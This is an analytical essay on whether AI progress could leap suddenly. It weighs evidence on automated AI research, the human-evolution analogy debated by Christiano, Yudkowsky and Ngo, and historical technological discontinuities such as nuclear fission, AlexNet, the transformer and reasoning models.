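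Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, technical workers reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be 2–4% a point over the same 16 points. The threshold is also uncertain. If *r* is 2.1, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% but still above the 2–4%. All these figures are averages since early 2025, so they would miss a recent strengthening, which Cunningham and colleagues think is likely.

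In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of those authors call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities."

METR has also tested AI agents directly, in a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. By the time of the test, people had made 82 improvements that together made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress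 roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while money spent on people kept producing results for longer.

This is the best evidence that the loop is still weak, because it measures results and doesn't come from a company selling AI. But it covers only one task, and extensive earlier work had already used up the easy improvements. Newer models may also do better.

Research spending offers another check on whether the loop could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older studies that one extra point on the index is worth as much as having roughly 16–35% more copies of the AI. How much this speeds up research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI workers. If *r* is 1, the loop would sustain itself only once that share reached about half the budget using the 35% figure, or practically all of it using the 16% figure.

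No company publishes the share, but OpenAI has published some indirect evidence. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from its September report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $600 buys four hours of human work, so the agents probably still cost less than the person using them. Once the cost of experiments is included, the agents' share is probably well below half. But spending on them quadrupled in about two months. Willison guesses that the last rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

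The published evidence therefore suggests that the loop has strengthened quickly but probably doesn't yet sustain itself. The margin is small enough that a different estimate of *r* could reverse this conclusion.

### Automated researchers and the missing idea

Automated researchers could also revisit approaches that people passed over. Suppose one team has a 1% chance a year of finding the neglected part B in the two-part example, for an average wait of a century. A hundred independent teams of AI agents would have a 63% chance a year, and an average wait of about one year. Companies could also afford to test stranger ideas. Few would pay a scientist to work for a year on an idea with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, but many might let an agent spend a few hundred dollars on it.

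If this happens while the rest of AI is immature, it ends the neglect early and the resulting jump is small. If it happens late, the search may find B when everything else is most developed. In the square-root case, repairing B after ten yearly doublings of A made performance jump 32-fold. If automated researchers then double A every month for five months before repairing B, A reaches 32,768, and bringing B up to the same level makes performance jump 181-fold.

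The order depends on what automated researchers are good at. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making existing models run more efficiently, and less where they are expensive to check, such as designing new architectures. A new approach that looks worse than LLMs until somebody spends heavily on it is very expensive to check, so automated research may start by improving A. If the hundred teams are copies of one model, they may also all overlook the same things, which would leave their combined chance close to the original 1%.

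They might still find B by accident. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system built to improve benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from much less data and keep learning while in use. Narrow progress could then quickly become broad. Such an algorithm would partly resemble the one Byrnes expects, but it would have come from an ordinary effort to make LLMs cheaper.

Some of Byrnes's critics conclude that the next paradigm will be one more step in a continuous process of AI doing AI research. Byrnes doubts that LLMs would find that paradigm by themselves. He also argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that it may not matter if they do, because the world before the new paradigm is the lesser problem and most people in AI alignment already work on it.

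Writing most of a company's code does not show that agents can find a new paradigm. Even if they do find one, its effect could still be abrupt, because continuous research can produce an abrupt result. LLMs that could find the new paradigm could presumably also help develop it, which would shorten the period Byrnes worries about. A thousand agents working at human speed could do thirty person-years of work, his upper estimate, in about eleven days if they could divide it perfectly and had enough machines for their experiments.

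## Whether human evolution is an example

The most discussed example of a decisive ingredient added late to a developed system is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor some six million years ago. Human brains are similar in design to those of great apes and about three times the size, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If a modest addition to an ape's brain made the difference, then evolution had produced a capable animal over a very long period without that ingredient, and the animal's abilities leapt once it was added.

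AI Impacts separates the argument from human evolution into two. The "hominid variation" argument is that humans are vastly more successful than their closest relatives despite a short evolutionary distance, so AI research might also hit a jump somewhere near human level. The "brain scaling" argument is that humans' larger brains caused this success, so more hardware will make AI disproportionately better. People with larger brains also tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence, and small differences in intelligence seem to matter a lot for work such as inventing new theories in physics.

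Brain scaling is the less convincing of the two. In Davidson's model, effective compute in the largest training run grows about threefold a year, so if brain size alone turned apes into humans, one might expect a comparable step from AI every year. Tripling training compute adds about seven points on the index that Cunningham and colleagues use, less than half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gain is useful, but it seems smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. LLMs may scale differently from brains, however.

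### What evolution selected for

Christiano accepts that human abilities rose abruptly, and explains this by which traits natural selection favours. The tasks a chimpanzee faces have little to do with designing technology or accumulating culture, so a simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at those things could have been available for a long time without spreading. Selection doesn't favour skills because they will matter many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing on knowledge, even if their group would gain enormously. When conditions changed and these skills began to help individuals reproduce, selection could favour them quite suddenly. Progress in reproductive success may have been smooth throughout, even though technology advanced abruptly.

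AI developers, by contrast, aim at usefulness all along, so Christiano expects them to find such a change early. He grants that a skill can quickly go from irrelevant to important while a single AI is being trained, as it can in evolution, but he doesn't think this happens to the research community as a whole.

On this reply, a highly developed system did lack an easy and powerful improvement for a long time because nothing was selecting for it, and a leap followed. The only claim denied is that developers are neglectful in the same way. If Christiano is right about apes, human evolution supports steps 1 to 4 of the gradualist's argument, and whether the argument succeeds depends on step 5.

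Christiano also limits how much the human case should change anyone's view. Suppose someone gave his explanation a 50% chance of being true before considering the leap. The leap was then at least half as likely if intelligence improves smoothly under direct effort as it was if intelligence is naturally abrupt. The leap therefore favours the abrupt view by at most two to one, and someone who started at 10% for that view should end no higher than 18%. If the explanation had only a 20% chance, the limit would be five to one, and the 10% could rise to 36%. Yudkowsky answers, in the comments that Christiano and colleagues published, that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often don't deserve a high prior probability.

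Yudkowsky's main objection is that Christiano's explanation doesn't change the important fact that evolution produced humans, who can do nuclear physics, by adding a fairly small number of genes to an animal whose existing genes had only ever helped with an ape's life. He concludes that there must be places in the space of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side." He suggests that chimpanzees already have perception, concepts and several kinds of memory, and that adding some reflection might be enough to produce humans. He also asks why no other primate can drive a car with only ten times the human accident rate.

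But nobody has ever bred primates for driving, so the fact that other primates don't drive doesn't tell us whether a gradual path to it existed. AI Impacts thinks one did. It argues that if something had selected for human-like success, there would probably have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse. Yudkowsky agrees that the path should look at least somewhat different when people aim directly at generality. His objection shows that small changes can have enormous effects, which Christiano doesn't dispute, but it gives little evidence about how long people looking for those effects would take to find such a change.

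The two also disagree about the speed of what followed. Yudkowsky says that humans took 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI. That is a very short time for evolution, and he takes it to correspond to a month or less between AI that is mediocre at self-improvement and AI that is great at it. Christiano thinks that culture overtook genetic evolution at a point when the two were equally fast, and that it didn't start out enormously faster. Yudkowsky asks when in hominid history this crossover is supposed to have happened.

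A reader commenting on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the origin of *Homo sapiens* to around 200,000 years ago, agriculture to 12,000, the first known city to 9,000 and writing to perhaps 5,000. On these dates, 94% of our species' history came before farming. Another reader objects that hunter-gatherers already had sophisticated technology and depended on inherited methods of preparing food. Even so, spacecraft came after thousands of generations of accumulating knowledge, rather than directly from a change in the brain. The comparison with AI therefore depends heavily on how fast AI could do the equivalent.

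### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined two claims that Christiano's reply depends on. The first is that there are simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo gave about a 50% chance of being true. The second is that humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs, which he gave about a 30% chance.

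If the two answers are independent, the probability that both are yes is only 15%. A commenter pointed this out and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards fast takeoff. Ngo answered that each further level of detail made him less confident that he was still arguing about the right thing, and left out more of the relevant considerations.

On the first question, Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. They have different consequences for the claim about neglect:

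| Explanation | Ngo's credence that it matters most | Was culture neglected? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culture isn't very useful until a species has other skills | 40% | No, it wasn't yet worth having |
| Culture would have been useful, but selection on individuals missed it | 45% | Yes |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without strong general skills | 15% | No, it was too difficult |

The first explanation has some mathematics behind it. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts on average for

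1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

generations of learners. This is the formula for Yudkowsky's nuclear pile again, with the same steep rise near the end. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the skill's expected life, from 10 to 20. Small improvements in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile. Ngo mentions group size as another possibility, since culture may be much more useful to an animal with more neighbours to learn from.

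One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Each skill might cross its own threshold at a different time, so the total number of skills could still grow smoothly. Ngo thought this was a good point, but replied that accuracy probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others. For example, if a learner must get all 20 steps of a technique right, increasing accuracy per step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of success from 12% to 36%, and increasing it to 99% raises the chance to 82%.

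The second explanation, from Christiano, is that language is hard to evolve because it is useless to a speaker with no listeners, speakers can lie, and listeners who learn something valuable may never repay the favour. Ngo has doubts about this explanation because altruism evolved in other animals despite similar obstacles, perhaps first among relatives. He still gives it the most weight because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

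The third would apply if, say, an infant's ability to learn language relies on general abilities that evolved earlier. Ngo thinks this would also favour a fast takeoff, because developers might be able to add some important skills quickly once their AIs had the prerequisites.

So Ngo gives a 55% probability to explanations in which the ingredient was missing for reasons other than neglect. If one of those is correct, human evolution is a poor example for both sides of the argument about neglect. It would still show a leap, but more attention wouldn't necessarily have prevented the leap.

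Rohin Shah replied in the comments that simple changes must have existed, since otherwise humans could hardly have evolved, and that the important question is whether people will fail to find the equivalent changes to AI. He thinks the goal of the optimisation matters more than how skilfully it is done. Even if researchers were no better at optimising than evolution, he would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AI by its usefulness. He also objected to saying that evolution had overlooked culture. He compared evolution to someone who studies physics for years and then takes up abstract algebra. They learn algebra unusually fast, but their ability jumps only because they hadn't been trying to learn it before.

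In Shah's example, whether evolution neglected culture depends on the goal. Culture was extremely valuable for building a civilisation, and evolution put far too little effort into it for that purpose, but a little culture may have been worth nothing to an ape trying to raise offspring. Ngo answers that culture eventually became very good for reproduction too, so one could equally say that evolution pursued its own goal badly. Shah doesn't think this is wrong but finds it unhelpful, because humans are so much better than evolution at planning ahead.

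Ngo is less impressed by human foresight. He points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

His better argument is that developers don't design modern AI in detail. They choose a training procedure and a measure of success, and training determines most of the rest. So they may want a useful AI but train it on whatever they can easily measure, hoping the skills will generalise. An ability that doesn't improve the measured scores could then stay undeveloped, much as culture did in apes. Unlike evolution, developers can change the measure if they notice that a system isn't useful in practice, but they often don't understand a network well enough to see which ability it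 lacks.

Ngo also asks whether insights and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are complements, like A and B in the square-root example, an insight found late brings a larger jump. He guesses that in AI they used to be closer to substitutes and may have been becoming more like complements. Evolution had no equivalent of hardware that becomes exponentially cheaper, so in this respect AI progress could be more abrupt than human evolution.

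### Social learning as the ingredient

AI Impacts doubts that humans owe their success mainly to superior individual intelligence, and suggests that language may have made groups more intelligent instead. Psychologists have a more specific version called the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with each other, and children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that apes lack.

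The main evidence comes from Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what an adult was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds. These are the average shares of correct responses:

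| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social: learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Social: communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Social: understanding goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and far better on social ones. But the most striking result, for learning from a demonstration, is based on only three trials per participant and makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children would average about 69% on the social tasks and the chimpanzees 49%, roughly halving the gap.

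Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall, but their scores differed on some of them. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%), while children were better at using a noise to infer where a reward was (85% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. If so, the ingredient would be part of individual reasoning after all.

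Age is another complication. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the researchers chose very young children so they could test them before they learned to read or went to school. The result suggests that a human brain doesn't give a toddler much of an advantage with physical problems, but it can't show how much of an adult's advantage comes from culture and how much from a fully grown brain.

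Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, compare studies of apes and children to discredited attempts to rank human groups by intelligence, which ignored differences in environment and test preparation. New Hampshire Public Radio describes their complaint that most apes in these studies lacked the children's early, intensive exposure to human gestures and give-and-take. The University of Sussex's *Revealing animal strengths* adds that researchers often compare caged, orphaned apes with children from intact families, and almost never give both groups exactly the same task.

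Herrmann and colleagues avoided some of these problems. Their apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre, in close contact with people, and took the same tests as the children. The children were also shyer than the apes, so discomfort with the situation probably doesn't explain the gap. But a German two-year-old has still had far more practice reading human signals than an ape in a sanctuary. If that practice explains part of the gap, then part of the ingredient comes from upbringing rather than genes.

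Herrmann and colleagues note that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and that people have in a sense selected dogs for life in human cultures. This suggests that selection can improve social skills without first making an animal cleverer, which slightly favours a yes to Ngo's first question. But dogs haven't developed a culture that accumulates, so the skills in these tests can't be the whole ingredient.

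Stout and Hecht (2017) describe a rival family of explanations, in which individual humans first evolved greater intelligence and more complex culture followed. Intelligence and culture may be hard to separate. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account, in which better food preparation allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, which allowed more culture, which made bigger brains still more useful. On this account, culture and biology reinforced each other, so it may be a mistake to ask which single ingredient apes were missing. Henrich also describes isolated populations that lost technologies such as boats when their numbers fell too low. Their brains hadn't changed, which is fairly good evidence that human technological ability depends in large part on culture.

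### What the AI counterpart of culture would be

Culture gives humans knowledge and a way of adding to it. LLMs already get most of that knowledge from the human writing they learn from. One reader of the same post doubts that an advanced language model would have been very useful in 1950, even with the right code and computing power, because there was no internet to train it on.

The order of events therefore differs from that in evolution. Apes had little culture to learn from, so being good at learning from others brought them little benefit, and because they were bad at it, they never built up much culture. LLMs had a huge stock of culture from the beginning, when they were still poor at using it, and developers have made each generation better at using it. If access to culture turned clever apes into humans, AI has been receiving the same ingredient gradually and in public. This is a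 better reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human leap than Christiano's general point about usefulness. It doesn't answer Byrnes's argument that the cortex proves that an undiscovered algorithm exists, which could use the same writing much better.

A related argument compares AI training to evolution. On this view, training might produce something inside an AI that improves much faster than training can improve it, as human civilisation advanced faster than genetic evolution. Pope rejects this analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The analogy is weak partly because genes can't record what an animal learns during its life, so before culture nearly all of that knowledge was lost at death. Culture removed this severe bottleneck. AI training has no bottleneck quite like it, since what a network learns from its data is stored directly in the network, and anyone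 with the file can copy it.

AI is further behind humans in adding to the stock. An LLM may work something out during one task and have no record of it in the next, unless somebody saves the result or includes it in later training. If AI systems could reliably keep and share what they learn, they would have an advantage no human culture has had, because files can be copied without losing accuracy. In the formula for copying skills, *p* would be practically 1. If a thousand copies each pooled a day's experience, every copy could gain nearly three years' worth, though much of it would be repetitive.

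One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that the gap between AI and humans can't be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and the only remaining difference is speed. But a difference in speed could be enough for a fast takeoff. Whether that difference would appear suddenly depends on how well partial versions of shared learning work. AI systems can already pass on written notes and stored files, so shared learning could improve gradually, as the use of human writing did. It would improve more abruptly if notes were a poor substitute for lasting changes to the network, and somebody then found an efficient way to make those changes.

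## What happened when new ideas were added to mature technologies

Much of the crowded-field argument depends on leaps being rare in the history of technology. The main attempt to count them is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and three colleagues last substantially updated in April 2020. They looked for technologies in which leaps might have occurred, using their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, and then for measures with enough historical data. They found 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. For each new record, they calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was, after subtracting the time since the previous record.

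Ten events put at least one measure more than 100 years ahead of a clear trend. Another 53 caused jumps that were smaller, or that broke a trend too vague to be sure. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, clear jump. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Her 2018 collection, which relied on jumps being rare, came out before this count.

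These percentages don't measure how often technologies in general leap, because the researchers went looking for leaps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the cases as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps, and the researchers treat their count as a loose upper bound. They may also have missed jumps in a few trends that they followed for only a short period. The results also depend on which curve they fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had already been accelerating.

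In the survey, a trend had on average a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, but about 14% of all progress came from such jumps, because each one made a lot of progress in little time. The annual rate is relevant to whether AI will jump next year, but the share of progress is more relevant to whether AI will go from human level to far beyond it in a single jump. That share is well above the 5% that Rohin Shah starts from, but the selection of cases inflates it, so the two figures may be compatible.

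### Most of the large jumps had no missing ingredient

Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic: the first two working telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. Grace explains why the flight was about 350 years ahead of the trend. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner.

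The 1919 jump came from gradual improvement, not a decisive new idea. Aeroplane range had improved until it passed a threshold, and 16 years of gains in speed then took effect all at once. Bostrom's AI with two subsystems works the same way. In both cases, someone who tracked the hidden improvement could have predicted the jump. Grace says the same of the missile, because rocket speeds had been rising faster than aeroplane speeds.

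Two other jumps came from people building things that probably weren't worth building. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and its owners never filled its holds. The Paris Gun of the First World War could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but it was inaccurate and the Germans used it mainly to frighten Parisians. Someone willing to spend far more than the result is worth can make this kind of leap without a new idea. Such leaps seem a poor model for AI, because companies already spend so much that few could outspend the rest fivefold.

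The Pyramid of Djoser began about a century of rapid record-breaking in pyramid building. The George Washington Bridge combined a new theory of bridge design with a site where a bridge was unusually valuable. Only the jumps in nuclear weapons and a superconductor were clearly due mainly to new basic science. So large jumps usually happened without a missing ingredient, which counts against the necessity claim in steps 1 to 4, at least for measures as narrow as these.

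Ceramic superconductors are the survey's clearest example of an idea that experts had reason to dismiss. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911 and slowly found others that worked at higher temperatures. A theory from 1957 seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a year later a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. Researchers had been trying to raise this temperature for decades but had little reason to look among ceramics. An ingredient can therefore stay missing even if people are working on every approach that looks promising.

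The kinds of measure that jumped are better evidence for the crowded-field view than the total number of jumps. AI Impacts classed 16 trends as "product features", such as the size of ships, which are desirable but far from the whole purpose of the product. These averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends came close to measuring what a product is for, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. They had two jumps in total, both smaller than a century's progress.

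This is what Christiano would expect if people mostly prevent jumps by working steadily on what they value, but six trends is a very small sample. Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into improving them. So the survey didn't test the crowded-field argument's main claim about why progress is smooth.

### Nuclear fission

Believers in sudden takeoff often cite the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. An explosive's power can be measured by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Over the thousand years or so before 1945, this figure doubled about twice, from around 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, raised it to about 4,500, or about eleven more doublings, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about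 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at more than 3,000 under other reasonable assumptions about the trend.

Physicists neglected nuclear fission for four years at most. James Chadwick discovered the neutron, the particle that splits uranium, in 1932. Two years later, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split some of it, but thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the decisive evidence in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained it.

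Four years of neglect can't account for a jump of 7,000 years. In the square-root example, the jump is as long as the absence because B only catches up to the level it would have reached through steady progress. Fission did more than catch up. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. No fuel falls in the roughly thousandfold gap between the best chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear one. If physicists had listened to Noddack in 1934, the bomb might have come sooner, but it would still have been about as far ahead of TNT.

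Nuclear weapons, the most famous leap in technology, therefore didn't need a long-neglected ingredient. They also show that Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions fails when no intermediate version is possible. No energy source lies between chemical and nuclear energy, and half the necessary uranium doesn't produce half an explosion. AI Impacts thinks the size of the jump comes from the difference in energy, not from the chain reaction itself. The equivalent question for AI is whether there is a similar gap between what LLMs do and what a brain does, and Shah sees no sign of one.

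Fission also needed a great deal of work after its discovery, as Christiano says new ideas usually do. It took six and a half years to get from the discovery to a bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in 2014 money, and about 90% of that went on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium. Scientists couldn't simply add fission to existing bombs, but they relied on mature industries for almost everything else, including the high explosives that squeezed the plutonium in the second bomb dropped on Japan. The jump in destructive power was still abrupt, because none of the unfinished stages could destroy a city. People inside the project had plenty of warning, but nearly everyone else didn't, because the work was secret.

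The jump also looks different when measured by cost. The same study estimates that another bomb of the 1945 type would have cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,400 per ton for TNT itself. Including development, the average for the first nine bombs was about $111,000 per ton. These estimates are rough, and they compare complete bombs with explosive material alone. They fit the economic argument that progress in value for money is smoother than progress in performance, but a country without the bomb would still have been at a military disadvantage.

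Byrnes lists nuclear chain reactions as "arguably" one of the breakthroughs that could have come much earlier. In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, he concedes that nobody could have produced one before the physics was known. He then asks why the next AI paradigm couldn't also be held up by something people don't yet understand. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such an idea would already have been found, but the delay in his example came from missing knowledge rather than neglect.

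### Suitcases, baseball bats and Bitcoin

Byrnes's other examples involve more neglect and much smaller effects. Wheels are thousands of years old and suitcases were common by 1900, but Bernard Sadow didn't apply for his patent on wheeled luggage until 1970. Major-league hitters have always wanted better bats, but the "torpedo" bat, which moves some of the wood from the tip towards the part that usually meets the ball, became widely known only in 2025. Most of what Bitcoin needed, including digital signatures and a way to prove that a computer had done some work, existed by the late 1990s, but its inventor didn't describe the complete design until 2008.

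These cases show that intelligent people who stand to gain can overlook a simple idea for years, but none shows that a very valuable idea can go unnoticed for that long. A wheeled suitcase is more convenient, and a better bat can give a hitter only a limited advantage. Bitcoin became extremely valuable, but its first working version was worth almost nothing. In 2010, somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. These cases fit Christiano's view that surprises are common where few people have much to gain, and that a new idea usually takes time to matter.

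### Neural networks in 2012

The ImageNet contest tested how well programs could recognise what was in a photograph. The contest's collection had more than a million labelled images in 1,000 categories, according to the AI Museum. A program made five guesses for each image, and made an error if all five were wrong. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports that the best entry in the first contest, in 2010, had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a deep neural network, which had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

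AlexNet's jump in accuracy was smaller than its reputation suggests. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses 16.4%, the error rate of the version that learned only from the contest's own images. AlexNet was three years ahead of the earlier trend when measured by error rate, four years by the logarithm of the error rate, and six by the reciprocal. The last two measures make more sense, because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. But the earlier trend covered only two years, so none of these figures is reliable.

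Most computer vision researchers had neglected neural networks in favour of programs that looked for features people had designed by hand. They had some justification. Yann LeCun had a network similar to AlexNet, but much smaller, reading handwritten digits by 1998, but nobody then had a million labelled photographs or an affordable way to train a network on them. The ImageNet collection of labelled photographs appeared in 2009. AlexNet's inventors trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games, and such cards had become practical to program for other work only around 2007.

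The network was the old part, and the data and chips were new. Someone could have achieved this result perhaps three years earlier. The square-root example would predict a jump of the same length, which is close to the measured size, though this may be a coincidence. The overhang of graphics chips existed because gamers had paid for it, as in the two-part example.

Neural networks took three more years to beat the 5.1% error rate of the better of two people who had tried the test. By then almost everyone in the field was using neural networks, which had once been a minority approach. The change was drastic for people who had spent their careers on other approaches, but anyone following the contest could see the error rate fall each year.

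### The transformer

Before 2017, the leading language programs were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. The most successful kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), dates from 1997. The transformer instead compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

The idea had not been neglected for long, if at all. Researchers had been adding this kind of comparison, called attention, to recurrent networks since 2014. Machine translation was a busy field, and other teams were trying to do without recurrence when a team at Google introduced the transformer and showed that attention was enough without recurrence. On a standard English-to-German translation test, their system scored 28.4, about two points above the best earlier result. That was a good result, but few people would have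 guessed from it what LLMs would be doing six years later.

The transformer's advantage grew as people used more computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares how much computation transformers and LSTMs need to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the scale of the largest models of 2017, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold. Other studies estimate 20-fold to 60-fold at similar scales.

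Someone who tested the transformer on a small machine would therefore have seen only about a tenth of its advantage over the LSTM, though even that would have been hard to ignore. But another method could have the same kind of curve and start lower, so that it looks worse than the existing one at any scale a small team can afford. People might then test it fairly, reject it, and miss something important. Misleading tests of this kind are a more plausible cause of neglect than carelessness. A small team would also be less likely to benefit from such a method, since its advantage would appear only on large machines. Byrnes's new algorithm would instead need to have its greatest advantage at small scale.

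*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) converts the transformer's advantage into years of progress. It estimates that better algorithms made training 20,000 times as efficient over nine years, and assumes that the transformer contributed a 7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20% of the total (log 7 ÷ log 20,000), or nearly two years of progress. A 77-fold gain would account for 44%, or about four years. The true figure could be higher if, as the study suggests, the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of computation. Even four years would be far less than the jumps of over a century that AI Impacts calls large.

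### Reasoning training

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of what people now call reasoning models. These LLMs write out many steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Of the AI cases, this one is closest to the argument, because developers added a method to systems they had already spent heavily to develop.

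The method's parts were well known. Reinforcement learning had produced AlphaGo in 2016, and in 2022 researchers at Google showed that LLMs solve more problems when they write out their steps. Several groups then trained models on the models' own correct solutions. But the method needs an LLM that sometimes gets the right answer by itself, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. This requirement, and the work of making the method reliable, seem to explain its absence before 2024 better than neglect does.

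Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record holder in June 2024, a score of 130.0 on its Capabilities Index. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview scored 135.8 and o1-mini 136.6. How many years of progress this represents depends on the earlier pace. The records rose by 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch puts the trend for models without reasoning training at 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI puts the overall trend before April 2024 at about 8. The sizes below are simple arithmetic from these scores, not Epoch's own estimates:

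| Earlier pace | Step to o1-preview | Step to o1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points a year | 23 months | 27 months |
| 6 points a year | 12 months | 13 months |
| 8 points a year | 9 months | 10 months |

AI Impacts would subtract the twelve weeks that had passed, so the jump was between half a year and two years. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for o1-mini is 133 to 138, which would make the jump 3 to 8 points.

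Rivals caught up quickly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored 139.7, above both of OpenAI's September models but below the full o1, released in December. Models without reasoning training passed o1-mini in February 2025, five and a half months after its release. The new method produced a jump, but OpenAI's lead lasted only months in a field where others were already working on similar ideas.

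### Neglect and the size of the jump

The cases differ in how long people neglected the idea, what they added it to, how big a jump it produced, and how long it took to have a large effect.

| Case | Was the idea neglected? | What people added it to | Size of the jump | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear fission | For about four years, because physicists misread their results | The industry and weapons of the 1940s | About 7,000 years in power per kilogram, with no clear gain in cost | Six and a half years from discovery to bomb |
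| Ceramic superconductors | Probably, because theory seemed to rule them out | Decades of work on superconductors | 140 years in temperature | One year from the first such ceramic |
| Wheeled suitcases and torpedo bats | Yes, for decades | Finished products | Not measured, probably small | Short, once people noticed |
| Bitcoin | Yes, for perhaps ten years | Existing cryptography and the internet | Not measured, worth little at first | Several years |
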